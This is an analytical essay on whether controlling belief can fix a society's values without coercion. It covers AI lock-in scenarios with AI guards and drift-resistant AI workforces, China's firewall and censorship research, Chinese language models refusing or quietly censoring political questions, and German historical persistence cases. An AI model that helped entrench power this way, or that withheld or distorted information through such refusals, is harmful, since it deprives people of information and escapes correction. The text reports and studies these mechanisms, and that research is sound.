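# Can control over what people believe fix a society's values permanently without coercion?

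## What value lock-in is, and why most accounts of it rely on enforcement

Value lock-in is a point in a civilisation's history after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely ever to leave it. A society's distant descendants might otherwise have turned out devout or secular, egalitarian or rigidly ranked, kind to animals or indifferent to them, but lock-in puts most of those futures out of reach. The idea belongs to research on the long-term future, and it has become more pressing with advanced AI, which some researchers think could preserve a set of values for longer than any church or empire has.

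The definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They count a lock-in that lasts millions of years, even if it isn't eternal, provided that it substantially affects how good the long-run future is. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this definition the best he knows.

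An earlier definition, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it raises the question of who is unable to make the change. MacAskill points out that Ord's definition would miss the case of rulers who could reshape their society at any time but never will, because they never come to want to. If values can stay fixed because nobody wants to change them, then control over what people believe might be a way to fix them.

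The newer definition also has weaknesses. The paper that proposes it concedes that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument. The definition also applies only to powerful actors. A ruler who filters everyone else's news but reads widely in private may keep the public's opinions from changing without fixing the regime's own. Under this definition, belief control would therefore produce value lock-in only if it also shaped the beliefs of those in power.

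### The argument in *AGI and Lock-in*

Nothing in the definition mentions force. The most detailed argument that lock-in is possible does depend on it, though only at one step.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They ask what would then be feasible, and mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to do it.

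They first consider how values can be stored. Written texts preserve values poorly because nobody can ask, for example, the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a moral problem that a new technology raises. An AI system that had learned a set of values in detail, or a digital copy of a human mind, could answer such questions. Engineers can also protect digital information against decay almost perfectly. If they keep many copies and use the version that most copies share, the chance that random local damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Copies spread around the world would survive anything short of a global catastrophe or deliberate destruction.

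An institution that has stored its values also needs a workforce to act on them. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they die. AI systems could avoid both problems, but they would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might shift their goals. The paper proposes several checks on such drift. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them debate. Less informed copies could supervise better informed ones. An institution strongly opposed to change could even halt progress in philosophy. The paper treats this as the less certain part of its case, since it cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

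The remaining threat is opposition from outside. Here the paper assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic superiority, which tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. AI systems do all the work it depends on, so a strike or mutiny cannot bring it down, and it can afford to watch everyone else. The paper estimates that in 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more rented for about $10 an hour, and the price of computation had been falling for decades. One AI guard for every person would therefore be affordable, though the paper describes this as excessive. Such guards would probably be enough to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival institution of similar strength or settling parts of space beyond the institution's reach.

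Coercion, roughly the threat or use of punishment or force, first enters at this step, because suppressing rivals involves threatening people, while storing values and testing machines does not. Authoritarian governments today work hard to control which ideas spread, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see little reason for a dominant institution to do so, because a population that cannot threaten it can think what it likes. They allow a possible exception for arguments that might unsettle the AI systems themselves. In their argument, force makes opinion irrelevant. Someone who suspects that controlling belief could lock in a society's values has to show the reverse, that sufficiently settled opinion could make force unnecessary.

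MacAskill's retelling still relies on enforcement. He imagines a dominant power that gives an AGI the goal of upholding a constitution, along with police and military robots that obey it. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, so this kind of lock-in requires an armed enforcer but not a world government.

Finnveden and colleagues rely on enforcement partly because they set out to show that lock-in is feasible. Showing this under favourable assumptions is enough, and overwhelming force is a very favourable assumption. They also say that the world's values might stabilise by default, given four conditions: no major technologies left to invent, people who live indefinitely, AI that its owners can cheaply and stably align with any goal, and no competitive advantage for one set of values over another. None of these conditions involves an enforcer or control over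 belief, but the paper gives this possibility only a few lines.

### Lock-in that people endorse

Ord had already allowed for a terrible future that its inhabitants like. EA Forum's *Dystopia*, an encyclopedia-style entry, summarises his typology, which sorts permanent dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them: undesired if nobody does, enforced if some do, and desired if most do. However, the entry illustrates desired dystopias with an example unrelated to persuasion, Nick Bostrom's imagined civilisation of brilliant machines without consciousness, in which no one is left to benefit from the progress.

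MacAskill comes closer to describing lock-in without enforcement. He thinks the population of a dictatorship after AGI would be much more likely to sincerely endorse the regime than to secretly hate it, as people tend to imagine, because the regime would have chosen the population's preferences. Most of the beings in such a world would probably be AI systems, whose makers decide what they want, and with enough technology people could choose the preferences of human children too. A ruler would then have no rebellion to fear, so, MacAskill writes, "there is no need to surveil and control your citizens". Values could also be locked in without a dictator. If moral progress depends on new generations thinking differently from their parents, a free society that designed its successors to share its present morals would end that progress.

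So a fixed set of values does not logically require a police force, but it is less clear how far this applies to persuasion. MacAskill's rulers can do without guards because they know for certain that nobody will rebel, and that certainty comes from design. Teachers, censors, chatbots and anyone else who shapes beliefs by ordinary means lack this certainty, because the people they influence already have preferences, discuss what they hear with one another and sometimes learn facts that contradict what they were told.

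Ozzie Gooen (2025) explores lock-in by ordinary means in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a short piece of openly speculative fiction about AI assistants for rival political camps. Gooen complains that writers in this area have said a lot about value lock-in and very little about epistemic lock-in, and he suspects this is a mistake. He considers epistemic lock-in the bigger problem because he expects people's ways of forming beliefs to change their values more than the other way round. He offers no evidence for this, though much depends on it.

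The complaint was soon out of date. Three months later, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed that chatbots and their users could entrench one another's beliefs in a loop with no enforcer. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by thirty researchers including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addresses the dangers AI poses to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a "trust trap", in which an assistant fits a user's preferences closely, so the user trusts it and relies on it more, and the growing reliance ties the user to the preferences the assistant learned in the past. This is a model of one person, a far smaller case than the lock-in of a civilisation, but it involves no punishment.

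Epistemic entrenchment is a name for the general condition in which beliefs or values persist because the information, teaching and tools people rely on make alternatives hard to encounter, believe or express. The term also has a technical sense in the logic of belief revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that Peter Gärdenfors used it for an ordering of a reasoner's beliefs by their value in inquiry, with the least entrenched given up first when some belief has to go. That ordering is a guide to how a rational mind should change its beliefs, while entrenchment here is a condition of a society and may have nothing rational about it.

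### What counts as coercion

Whether entrenchment can do without coercion depends on what the word covers, and philosophers disagree about that. Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in an essay of 1969. On his account, in the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, one person coerces another when six conditions hold:

- the coercer aims to keep the other person from doing something;
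- the coercer communicates a claim to that person;
- the claim is that doing it will lead the coercer to bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it;
- the other person finds this credible;
- the other person does not do the thing;
- part of the reason is to make the consequence less likely.

Coercion on this account is a threat that works. Handcuffs do not qualify, since a person in handcuffs makes no choice.

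Nozick then has to separate threats from offers, which requires a baseline of how things would normally go. His own example shows why the baseline is hard to choose. An owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave has learned to expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a human being. Alan Wertheimer used the moral comparison, so that a proposal is a threat if it would leave people worse off than they ought to be. For the threat to be coercive, he also required that they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The baseline problem also arises for entrenchment, because people who grew up with filtered information may have no other normal to compare it with.

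The main rival account, in Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), draws on an older tradition. It holds that a coercer creates or draws on a large difference in power to constrain what another person can do, typically by force, violence or the threat of them. Anderson's model cases include prison and the criminal law, which is a standing threat that shapes broad patterns of behaviour. This account suits the study of censorship better than Nozick's list does, because a law against dissent affects many people who never seriously consider dissenting, and a list of particular actions they gave up would not capture its effect.

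Coercion here means getting people to comply by threatening or using punishment or force, which covers both Nozick's threats and Anderson's prisons. Enforcement is the continuing use of coercion to keep a value or rule in place. Neither term implies a moral verdict, because whether punishment is sustaining a belief is a question of fact, regardless of whether the punishment is justified. Mere disapproval does not count as coercion. John Stuart Mill would have objected to that exclusion, since he wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that social stigma was often more effective than the legal penalty behind it. He also observed that shutting people out of earning a living works about as well as imprisoning them. The definition allows for this, since a government or employer that takes away a dissenter's job has punished the dissenter.

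Some cases are hard to classify. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether people can be coerced through the norms that developers build into an AI system, and notes that if so, the coercers are the people who choose the norms, and the AI is only their means. Suppose an assistant declines to help with an essay against some accepted view. Under the definition used here, this is not coercion, because the user loses a service but suffers no penalty and can still write the essay. It would be coercion if a government punished people for turning to any other source of help.

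### Three separate claims

Talk of lock-in through belief tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

- Entrenchment can begin without coercion. People come to rely on a source of information or a teacher by choice or by habit, and the alternatives fade.
- Its keepers can maintain it without coercion. Maintenance is continuing work that keeps beliefs in place without punishment, such as filtering, teaching or answering questions in a certain way.
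- It can last with no maintenance at all, because people pass the beliefs on unprompted after whoever first promoted them has stopped or gone.

Values can be imposed by coercion and then persist without it, or spread freely and later be maintained by coercion. For example, a conqueror might impose a faith by force, and parents might then choose to teach it to their children for centuries. Conversely, millions of people might freely adopt a popular chatbot, and a government might later jail anyone who offered a competitor. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts opinions over an afternoon is evidence about how entrenchment might begin, but about very little else. Learning whether beliefs last without maintenance requires looking at what happened after the maintenance stopped, and only historical evidence covers periods longer than a lifetime.

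Claims that maintenance is free of coercion deserve the most suspicion. A ministry that chooses every school's textbooks may never punish a pupil for disagreeing and yet fine a publisher who prints a rival book. The coercion then falls on a few suppliers rather than on readers. "Nobody is punished for what they believe" is a much weaker condition than "nobody is punished", and many systems that look uncoercive meet only the weaker one. Maintenance is also where AI could make the most difference. The first two steps of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* apply here unchanged, because machines that preserve a set of values without error and keep acting on them could run schools and answer questions as tirelessly as they could run a police force. Nobody has shown that teaching and answering questions would hold off rivals as well as police can.

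Eight cases bear on these claims. The first two, China's internet controls and the beliefs that did or did not outlast the powers that taught them, show what states have managed so far. The next three are chatbots that repeat people's views back to them, assistants built for rival worldviews, and echo chambers whose members learn to distrust outsiders. The sixth, the dispute over the origin of Covid-19, tests what happens when platforms follow expert consensus. The seventh, textbooks and the AI tutors that succeed them, concerns what children learn. The eighth, AI writing tools, concerns what words adults have available when they want to object.

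## China's internet controls, which work mostly through inconvenience and distraction

China has the most elaborate system of internet censorship in the world, yet most of the people it affects have never faced a threat. Its best-known part, the Great Firewall, has operated since 2003 and blocks selected foreign websites in mainland China, including Google, YouTube, Facebook, the BBC and The New York Times. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their traffic through a computer abroad. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the economists Chen and Yang (2018) counted more than a dozen tools for getting around the firewall in 2015, some free and others costing up to $25 a month. The government could disrupt these tools far more than it does. It cuts some of them off every March, during the annual session of the People's Congress, and then mostly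 leaves them alone.

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that a barrier people can easily cross suits the Chinese government better than a perfect one would, because most people never bother to cross it and many do not know it is there.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) sorts Chinese censorship into three methods. One is fear, in which the threat of punishment leads people to censor themselves. Chinese speech laws are vague enough to cover many ordinary posts, but officials mostly use them against journalists, activists, academics, entertainers and people with large online followings.

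Friction increases the time, money or effort needed to reach a piece of information. The Great Firewall, deleted posts, slow connections and keyword filters all create friction, though some users get around the filters by coining new words. Roberts compares friction to a tax because people can still reach the information if they are willing to spend the extra time, money or effort.

Flooding makes competing or distracting information so plentiful that people miss the unwanted kind. Government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year under false names. Most are cheerful, some have nothing to do with politics, and many are timed for a crisis. Newspapers also receive instructions to run coordinated stories at sensitive moments. According to a summary of Roberts's book *Censored* (2018), leaked emails from a local propaganda office show that the aim was to keep debates from starting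 rather than to win them.

Friction works because people have more to read than time to read it, so a small delay is enough to send them elsewhere. Google's decline in China is some evidence for this. In 2010 the company stopped filtering its Chinese search results, and the government responded by slowing its services until only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and Google Plus went through. Roberts (2014) reports in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* that Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed had switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government was causing the delays. Slowness was only one cause of the decline, though, because the government had also blocked Google's unfiltered Hong Kong site and a large Chinese telecoms company had dropped Google search from its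 platform.

Censors' working hours provide a cleaner test. Fewer censors work at weekends, so sensitive posts stay up longer then. Roberts studied online discussion of 120 self-immolations in Tibet between 2011 and 2013, and found that discussion lasted longer when they happened at a weekend. The events were of the same kind, and the risk of discussing them was presumably much the same on any day. The main difference was how easily people could find one another's posts.

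Friction and flooding also anger people less than threats do, because people have to notice censorship before they can resent it, and someone whose page fails to load may blame the connection. A government that rules by threats has to tell people which subjects it forbids, which draws attention to them. Roberts compared similar social media users who had written similar posts, one of which censors had removed. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the same topic and to complain about censorship. In an experiment, people who saw a notice that an article was blocked were more likely to go on reading about its subject, and less likely afterwards to support internet regulation.

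These experiments cover mild censorship, such as a missing post or a blocked page, so they do not show that prison sentences backfire. Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that visible censorship often frightens people into silence, but that a government has to weigh this gain against the risk of drawing attention to what it wants to hide. This helps explain why China threatens a few prominent people and inconveniences everyone else.

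### How many people cross the firewall

Part of the evidence that inconvenience is enough comes from a 2015 survey of urban residents that Roberts analyses in the book. Only 60% of them had ever used the internet, and 52% of those users knew that the Great Firewall existed and that there were ways round it. That makes about 31% of everyone surveyed. Only 5% of everyone surveyed had ever crossed the firewall, so only about one in six of those who knew it was possible had done so.

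Survey respondents who knew about the firewall but had never crossed it mostly said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too bothersome. Very few mentioned fear. Those who did cross it tended to be young, well paid, well educated and interested in international politics. Respondents might have hidden their fear, but people's behaviour fits these answers. In 2014, about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong, where Twitter was freely available, posted on it each day, compared with 0.2% in mainland China.

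Friction is much weaker against something people already use. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which was popular on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used records of millions of individual actions on social media to trace the effects. Use of Instagram from the mainland fell, but millions of users acquired VPNs to keep their access, and a VPN opens every blocked site, not just Instagram. These users joined Twitter and Facebook, looked up blocked political pages on Wikipedia, followed Chinese activists and began discussing the protests, although they had shown little interest in politics before.

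Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Habit alone drives it, without the curiosity that attempts to hide something provoke in the better-known "Streisand effect", and without anger about censorship. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when censorship is sudden and blunt, and they do not conclude that it generally fails. Crises can have a similar result, since people then want news badly enough to go to the trouble of getting around the firewall. VPN use rose for a few days after a large explosion in the city of Tianjin in 2015, for example. The firewall seems best at keeping people from things they have never had and do not urgently want.

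### A field experiment on students in Beijing

The survey doesn't show whether people would read uncensored news if it were easy to reach. Chen and Yang tested this by giving students in Beijing a way around the firewall.

Accounts of the experiment give its size as either 1,800 or 1,400 because 1,807 undergraduates from two universities completed the first survey in November 2015, and 1,372 completed the last in April 2017. Both counts include students who already used some tool to get round the firewall, 331 of them in the first survey. Chen and Yang did not assign these students to any treatment, but continued to survey them as a comparison. They divided the other 1,476 at random into four groups.

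| Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | No | No |
| 328 | No | Yes |
| 313 | Yes | No |
| 650 | Yes | Yes |

Access meant a subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced blocked foreign outlets and explained how their coverage differed from that of the Chinese press. Over the next two months, students received four quizzes that each paid $2.50 for a correct answer, or $10 at most. They could find each answer within minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. One group received the encouragement without access, to test whether the messages alone changed what students told the researchers, and on almost every measure they did not.

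Free access by itself had almost no effect on the news that students read. Only a little over half of the students who received it switched it on, despite repeated reminders. Among students who won a free account with a Chinese video service at the same time, 86% activated that account within a week, so they were not simply ignoring the researchers' messages. Of those who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites. They spent their time mostly on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and the time they spent there did not rise in weeks with more politically sensitive news. They also did not turn to foreign news as the months went by.

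The newsletters also changed little, so unfamiliarity with these outlets was not the only reason students stayed away. The quizzes made a difference. While they were running, students who had access and encouragement and had switched the tool on spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on The New York Times.

The students also kept reading after the payments stopped. In a later draft of the paper, Chen and Yang estimate that the encouragement added 3.4 minutes a week over the remaining months, counting students who never switched the tool on as reading nothing. Paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on the site. The students' reading also rose with the news, more than doubling in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of powerful people, and again when Donald Trump spoke by telephone to the president of Taiwan. Both events came after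 the last quiz, when the payments had ended.

When the free subscription ran out, Chen and Yang offered it to everyone at $4.50 a month. About 23% of the students who had received both access and encouragement bought it, compared with less than 1% of those who had received no access. Including students who said they would buy some other tool, 52% of the group with access and encouragement were likely to keep their access. In one draft of the paper, about 21% of the students who had received access alone renewed, while in the other, 21% intended to. The second is more plausible, because both drafts also describe the 23% as significantly higher than the access-only group's renewal rate.

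### How the students' views changed

The students who received both treatments learned things that the domestic press had left out. On seven questions about recent sensitive events that the newsletters had not covered, they averaged almost one more correct answer than the other students. They did no worse on questions about events that Chinese outlets had reported, so foreign news had not replaced domestic news.

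Their opinions changed as well. On a scale from 0 to 10, their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than that of the students who had not been reading foreign news, and they rated its economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower. They were more likely to think that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change, and to consider it important to live in a democracy. The second of these is an evaluative belief, a belief about what is good or right rather than what is the case. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21.1%, but they were no more likely to report taking part in protests or voting in local elections.

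Chen and Yang ranked the students on all outcomes combined. The median student in the group with both treatments rose modestly, from the 47th percentile to the 55th. Chen and Yang also estimated what share of the students who did not already hold a given view adopted it because they used the tool. The median share across all outcomes was 44.8%, higher than the 3% to 8% in a well-known study of Fox News in the United States and higher than the effect of Chinese school textbooks on similar students. Both figures are consistent with the news having a large effect on the students who read it and a smaller average effect on the whole group, because some students did not read it.

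Reading uncensored news did not always make the students more accurate. Those given access and encouragement to read it predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, while the others predicted about 3,364. It closed at 3,307, so the others came closer. The encouraged students also became too optimistic about American growth. The experiment therefore shows that a new source of information can change opinions that censorship helped sustain, but not that every change makes those opinions more accurate.

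Fear probably does not explain the results. Chen and Yang asked half of the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half only had to say how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could identify any one student's view. The share who lacked complete trust was 68.9% when asked directly and 69.7% with the list, which suggests that students were not hiding their distrust. The high level of distrust also shows that people can be sceptical of their government and still have no interest in news that it blocks.

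Very little of what the encouraged students learned reached their roommates. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate without access was about 12 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang suggest that passing on such news may feel politically risky even when reading it does not. They also found that informed students wrongly assumed everyone else already knew, and that uninformed students did not know what to ask. Much of the result may reflect how little information spreads in ordinary conversation, since an earlier study of Harvard undergraduates found that politically neutral information spread at a similar rate, 10.3%. Existing users of the tools also had less opportunity to spread news, because three quarters of them already shared a room with another user.

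Chen and Yang then simulated extending each treatment to every student. Under existing conditions, 65% of students would correctly answer a quiz question about the Panama Papers. Free access for all would raise this only to about 68%, but free access with encouragement would raise it to 98%. The question had two possible answers, so if everyone who did not know guessed at random, the share who knew would be about 30% under existing conditions, 36% with free access, and 96% with free access and encouragement. The simulation leaves out any response by the government, which would surely notice a campaign on that scale.

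### Low demand keeps people in, but it is fragile

The experiment supports the idea that beliefs can persist without anyone punishing dissent. Chen and Yang explain this persistence using the "one-armed bandit", a standard model of learning named after the slot machine. In the model, a person repeatedly chooses between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one, and can learn the unfamiliar one's value only by trying it.

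In simplified terms, suppose a student underestimates the value of reading foreign news, putting it at *v*, while the time and trouble of reading it amount to *c*. If *v* is below *c*, the student never reads any and so never discovers the mistake, which can last indefinitely without anyone defending it. Free access reduces *c* but leaves *v* unchanged, so it may achieve very little if *v* is far below *c*. Adding a prize *p* gets the student to read the news if *v* + *p* exceeds *c*. The student then revises *v*, and keeps reading after the prize is gone if the new estimate is higher than *c*.

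The students' beliefs changed as this model predicts. Those who received both treatments came to think that foreign outlets added more to what they could learn at home, while the students without access continued to see little value in them. Chen and Yang acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out other explanations, such as habit formation or a one-time mental effort. Whatever the explanation, the students given free access alone stayed inside the filtered system for as long as 18 months.

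The same evidence counts against the idea that such beliefs are hard to dislodge. A few newsletters and at most $10 changed what many students read for more than a year. The students had little demand for the alternative because they had never tried it. Trying it was enough to change their minds, so their low demand was far from locked in.

This fragility also suggests that the firewall may matter less for stopping the few people who look for foreign news than for stopping anyone who might persuade the rest to look. If so, the low demand depends on the government keeping the firewall up. Chen and Yang warn that their results do not mean the government could safely take it down, because foreign outlets could then advertise to Chinese readers and encourage them to read foreign news on a larger scale than the experiment did. The experiment removed the barrier for a few hundred students while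 the media and nearly everyone around them stayed the same, so it cannot show what would happen if the firewall came down for the whole country.

China's controls also do little to limit the information available to powerful people. The students who already used circumvention tools came from richer and better-connected families than the rest, and Roberts describes the firewall as a regressive tax that the privileged can easily afford. Such a barrier could keep the public's views fixed while the next generation of leaders changed theirs, which would fall short of value lock-in.

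The results of this one experiment may not generalise far. The students attended elite universities, 2016 and 2017 were unusually eventful, and about a quarter of the original participants had dropped out by the end. Foreign news also does not always undermine a government. Chen and Yang cite a study which found that East Germans who watched West German television became more supportive of the communist regime. Access to an outside source can change people's views, but the direction of the change depends on what they find there and what they use it for.

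### Chinese language models

The firewall was built when people looked for information by visiting websites. Many now ask a language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions in conversation. A model can make information harder to get by refusing to answer, and its refusals are easier to measure than the habits of censors.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted how often models from different countries refused questions about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, also refused very often when asked in Russian. Not every refusal is censorship. The count includes some replies in which a model said it did not know the person, and the American models Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other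 languages.

A later study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse requests that could help people act together than requests that merely expressed a political position. This was true even when the proposed activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. In 2013, Roberts and two colleagues found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

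The models, however, refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone. Misclassification probably doesn't explain these refusals. When the researchers asked the same models to classify such requests instead of answering them, the three that completed the task correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical ones as having no prospect of collective action.

If Roberts is right about backlash, a refusal is a clumsy way to censor, because the user can see it. A shortened answer, or a fluent one that leaves out the main point, would be harder to notice and is also harder to measure. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used AI to write 30 questions that an ordinary user might ask about each sensitive topic and to label each answer as censored or not. A yes-or-no label makes it possible to compare thousands of answers, but it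 does not distinguish a flat refusal from a half-true reply. Studies that count refusals may therefore miss the censorship that users are least likely to resent.

Flooding could reach models developed outside China, even if the companies that make them have no agreement with the Chinese government. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, which includes coordinated newspaper stories and hundreds of millions of official posts. They can't collect posts that censors have already deleted. A model trained on what remains might repeat official accounts, especially in Chinese, because they appeared more often in its training data. The strength of this effect would depend on how much state media the data contain, how carefully the developer filters them, and what further training the model receives. Claude and GPT refuse more often in Chinese, which shows that a model's behaviour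 can vary with the language of the question, but not that propaganda is the reason.

This kind of influence would require no threat against the foreign developer or its users. It would also remove the inconvenience that Roberts's account depends on, because the official version would be the quickest answer to users' questions. But a developer who noticed the problem could add other sources or retrain the model without being punished.

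### Where the coercion remains

China's system mostly does not coerce readers, but it does coerce the people and companies that supply them with information. As of early 2018, Chen and Yang knew of no case in which the authorities had charged someone for visiting a blocked website. The authorities did prosecute people who spread blocked material to large groups, typically on charges such as "disrupting social order". Roberts reports that many journalists, activists and social media users with large followings had been imprisoned or otherwise punished for what they said.

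Ordinary users meet much of this friction because the state puts companies under threat. Social media companies have to hire censors to comply with government regulations, and Chinese news outlets risk severe commercial and political consequences if they publish what the state objects to. A reader who cannot find a post has not been coerced, but the company that deleted it may have had little choice. Similarly, AI users could meet only friction when a model refuses to answer, even if the state coerced its developer. Refusal rates alone are not enough to tell whether the developer was following orders, acting from caution or training on text that censors had already filtered.

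Friction also makes the remaining coercion easier. Because few people cross the firewall, the government can more easily watch them and direct its threats at them. Roberts argues that the firewall separates a sceptical minority from the wider public, whose support the minority would need to have much political effect. The government therefore does not have to frighten most citizens if it can frighten the few who might reach them.

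Students could choose whether to cross the firewall, but Chen and Yang were much less free to suggest that they should. The tool they gave out was legal to use, and they encouraged students to use it with only a few emails and a very small payment. Even so, they kept their description of the tool vague to avoid pressure from university administrators, and political pressure at the lower-ranked university led them to stop recruiting early.

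## Beliefs that outlived the powers that taught them, and beliefs that did not

China's firewall is still up, so nobody can observe what Chinese citizens would believe a generation after its removal. Two German cases have a longer record. Hatred of Jews lasted in some German towns for about six centuries, though almost no Jews lived there for much of that time. East Germany's communist state spent over 40 years shaping its citizens' views of what a government is for, then abruptly ceased to exist.

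### Six centuries of antisemitism in German towns

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population between 1348 and 1350. Many people accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells, and in much of Germany townspeople murdered their Jewish neighbours. The pope intervened on the Jews' behalf, and the medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier declared the accusation false. In Basle and Strasbourg the town councils meant to protect their Jewish residents until crowds overruled them, so in those towns, at least, the authorities did not impose the hatred.

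Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, used these massacres as a sign of where medieval antisemitism was strongest, and asked whether it was also strongest in the same places after the First World War. They found 325 towns that had Jewish communities in both periods and clear records of what happened during the plague. Pogroms had taken place in 235 of them.

| Measure | Towns without a plague pogrom | Towns with one |
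|---|---|---|
| Violent attack on Jews in the 1920s (% of towns) | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Vote for the antisemitic DVFP, 1924 (%) | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Vote for the Nazi Party, 1928 (%) | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed, 1938 (% of towns) | 79.1 | 93.8 |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The differences mostly remained when Voigtländer and Voth accounted for each town's size and its shares of Jews and Protestants. The differences also remained when they compared each town with its nearest neighbours with the opposite history, typically about 20 miles away. A general taste for extremism doesn't seem to explain them, because the Communist Party did not do noticeably better in the pogrom towns, and the DNVP, a right-wing party that had expelled several of its loudest antisemites, did about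 2.7 percentage points worse. Nazi schooling can't explain the attacks and votes of the 1920s either, because they came before it.

Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. For several generations, parents apparently passed on hostility towards Jews to children who would never meet any. Voigtländer and Voth found no evidence that institutions or civic organisations sustained this hostility. This is fairly good evidence that a value can last for centuries without a state to enforce it.

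This case is weaker evidence that a value can last without maintenance. Passion plays often portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, and some churches and houses carried demeaning sculptures of them. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 massacre of Jews every year until 1968. Voigtländer and Voth suggest only that these customs may have helped antisemitism persist, but the customs still count as maintenance, even though nobody coordinated them.

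The effect is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Attacks were recorded in the 1920s in 19 of 232 pogrom towns and 1 of 88 towns without a pogrom, so one more attacked town in the second group would have cut the ratio between the two rates from more than seven to under four. The other 213 pogrom towns had no recorded attacks that decade. When Voigtländer and Voth combined all six measures into one score, pogrom towns scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and their basic model explained only about 5% of the variation between towns. The medieval hatred was still statistically detectable after six centuries, but it was far from fixing what each town believed.

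### Where the link vanished

Among cities of the Hanseatic League, a northern trading network, a pogrom during the plague had essentially no bearing on antisemitism in the twentieth century. The link between the two was also weaker in southern cities open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750.

Voigtländer and Voth offer two explanations. Hostility to outsiders was expensive for people who lived by long-distance trade, so parents there had less reason to teach it. Fast-growing cities also took in many migrants who had not learned the local attitudes. When they tested population growth and industrialisation together, only growth made a significant difference, which suggests that the newcomers mattered more than modern industry. In a typical town before 1820, by contrast, migrants arriving in a generation made up only about 2% of the population, and Voigtländer and Voth calculate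 that more than half of its residents in 1920 had direct ancestors there in 1350.

Remote towns, whether in rugged country or far from any larger city, did not preserve the old attitudes more reliably than others.

The link with the Nazi vote was also weaker in 1930 and gone by 1933, after the party had toned down its antisemitism and attracted millions of voters who had other grievances.

### East Germans after reunification

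The second case, East Germany, has a clearer beginning and end. The Allies divided Germany in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans in either half thought about welfare. East Germans then lived under a state that controlled the schools, the press and television, and provided for them from childhood to old age. In October 1990 they came under West German institutions. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated the division and reunification as a natural experiment on whether a regime changes what people want from government.

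In 1997 and 2002, respondents to a large German household survey said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that only or mostly the state should do so. Some of this was self-interest, since the East had become poorer and received large transfers from the West. Accounting for those transfers reduced the gap by about a quarter on average.

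The difference between age groups is the best evidence that the regime itself had an effect. The gap between East and West was 21 to 49 points, depending on the question, among people born in 1930 or earlier, and 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975. Easterners in the younger group had lived under communism only in their childhood and early teens. In the West, older people were less favourable to the state than younger ones.

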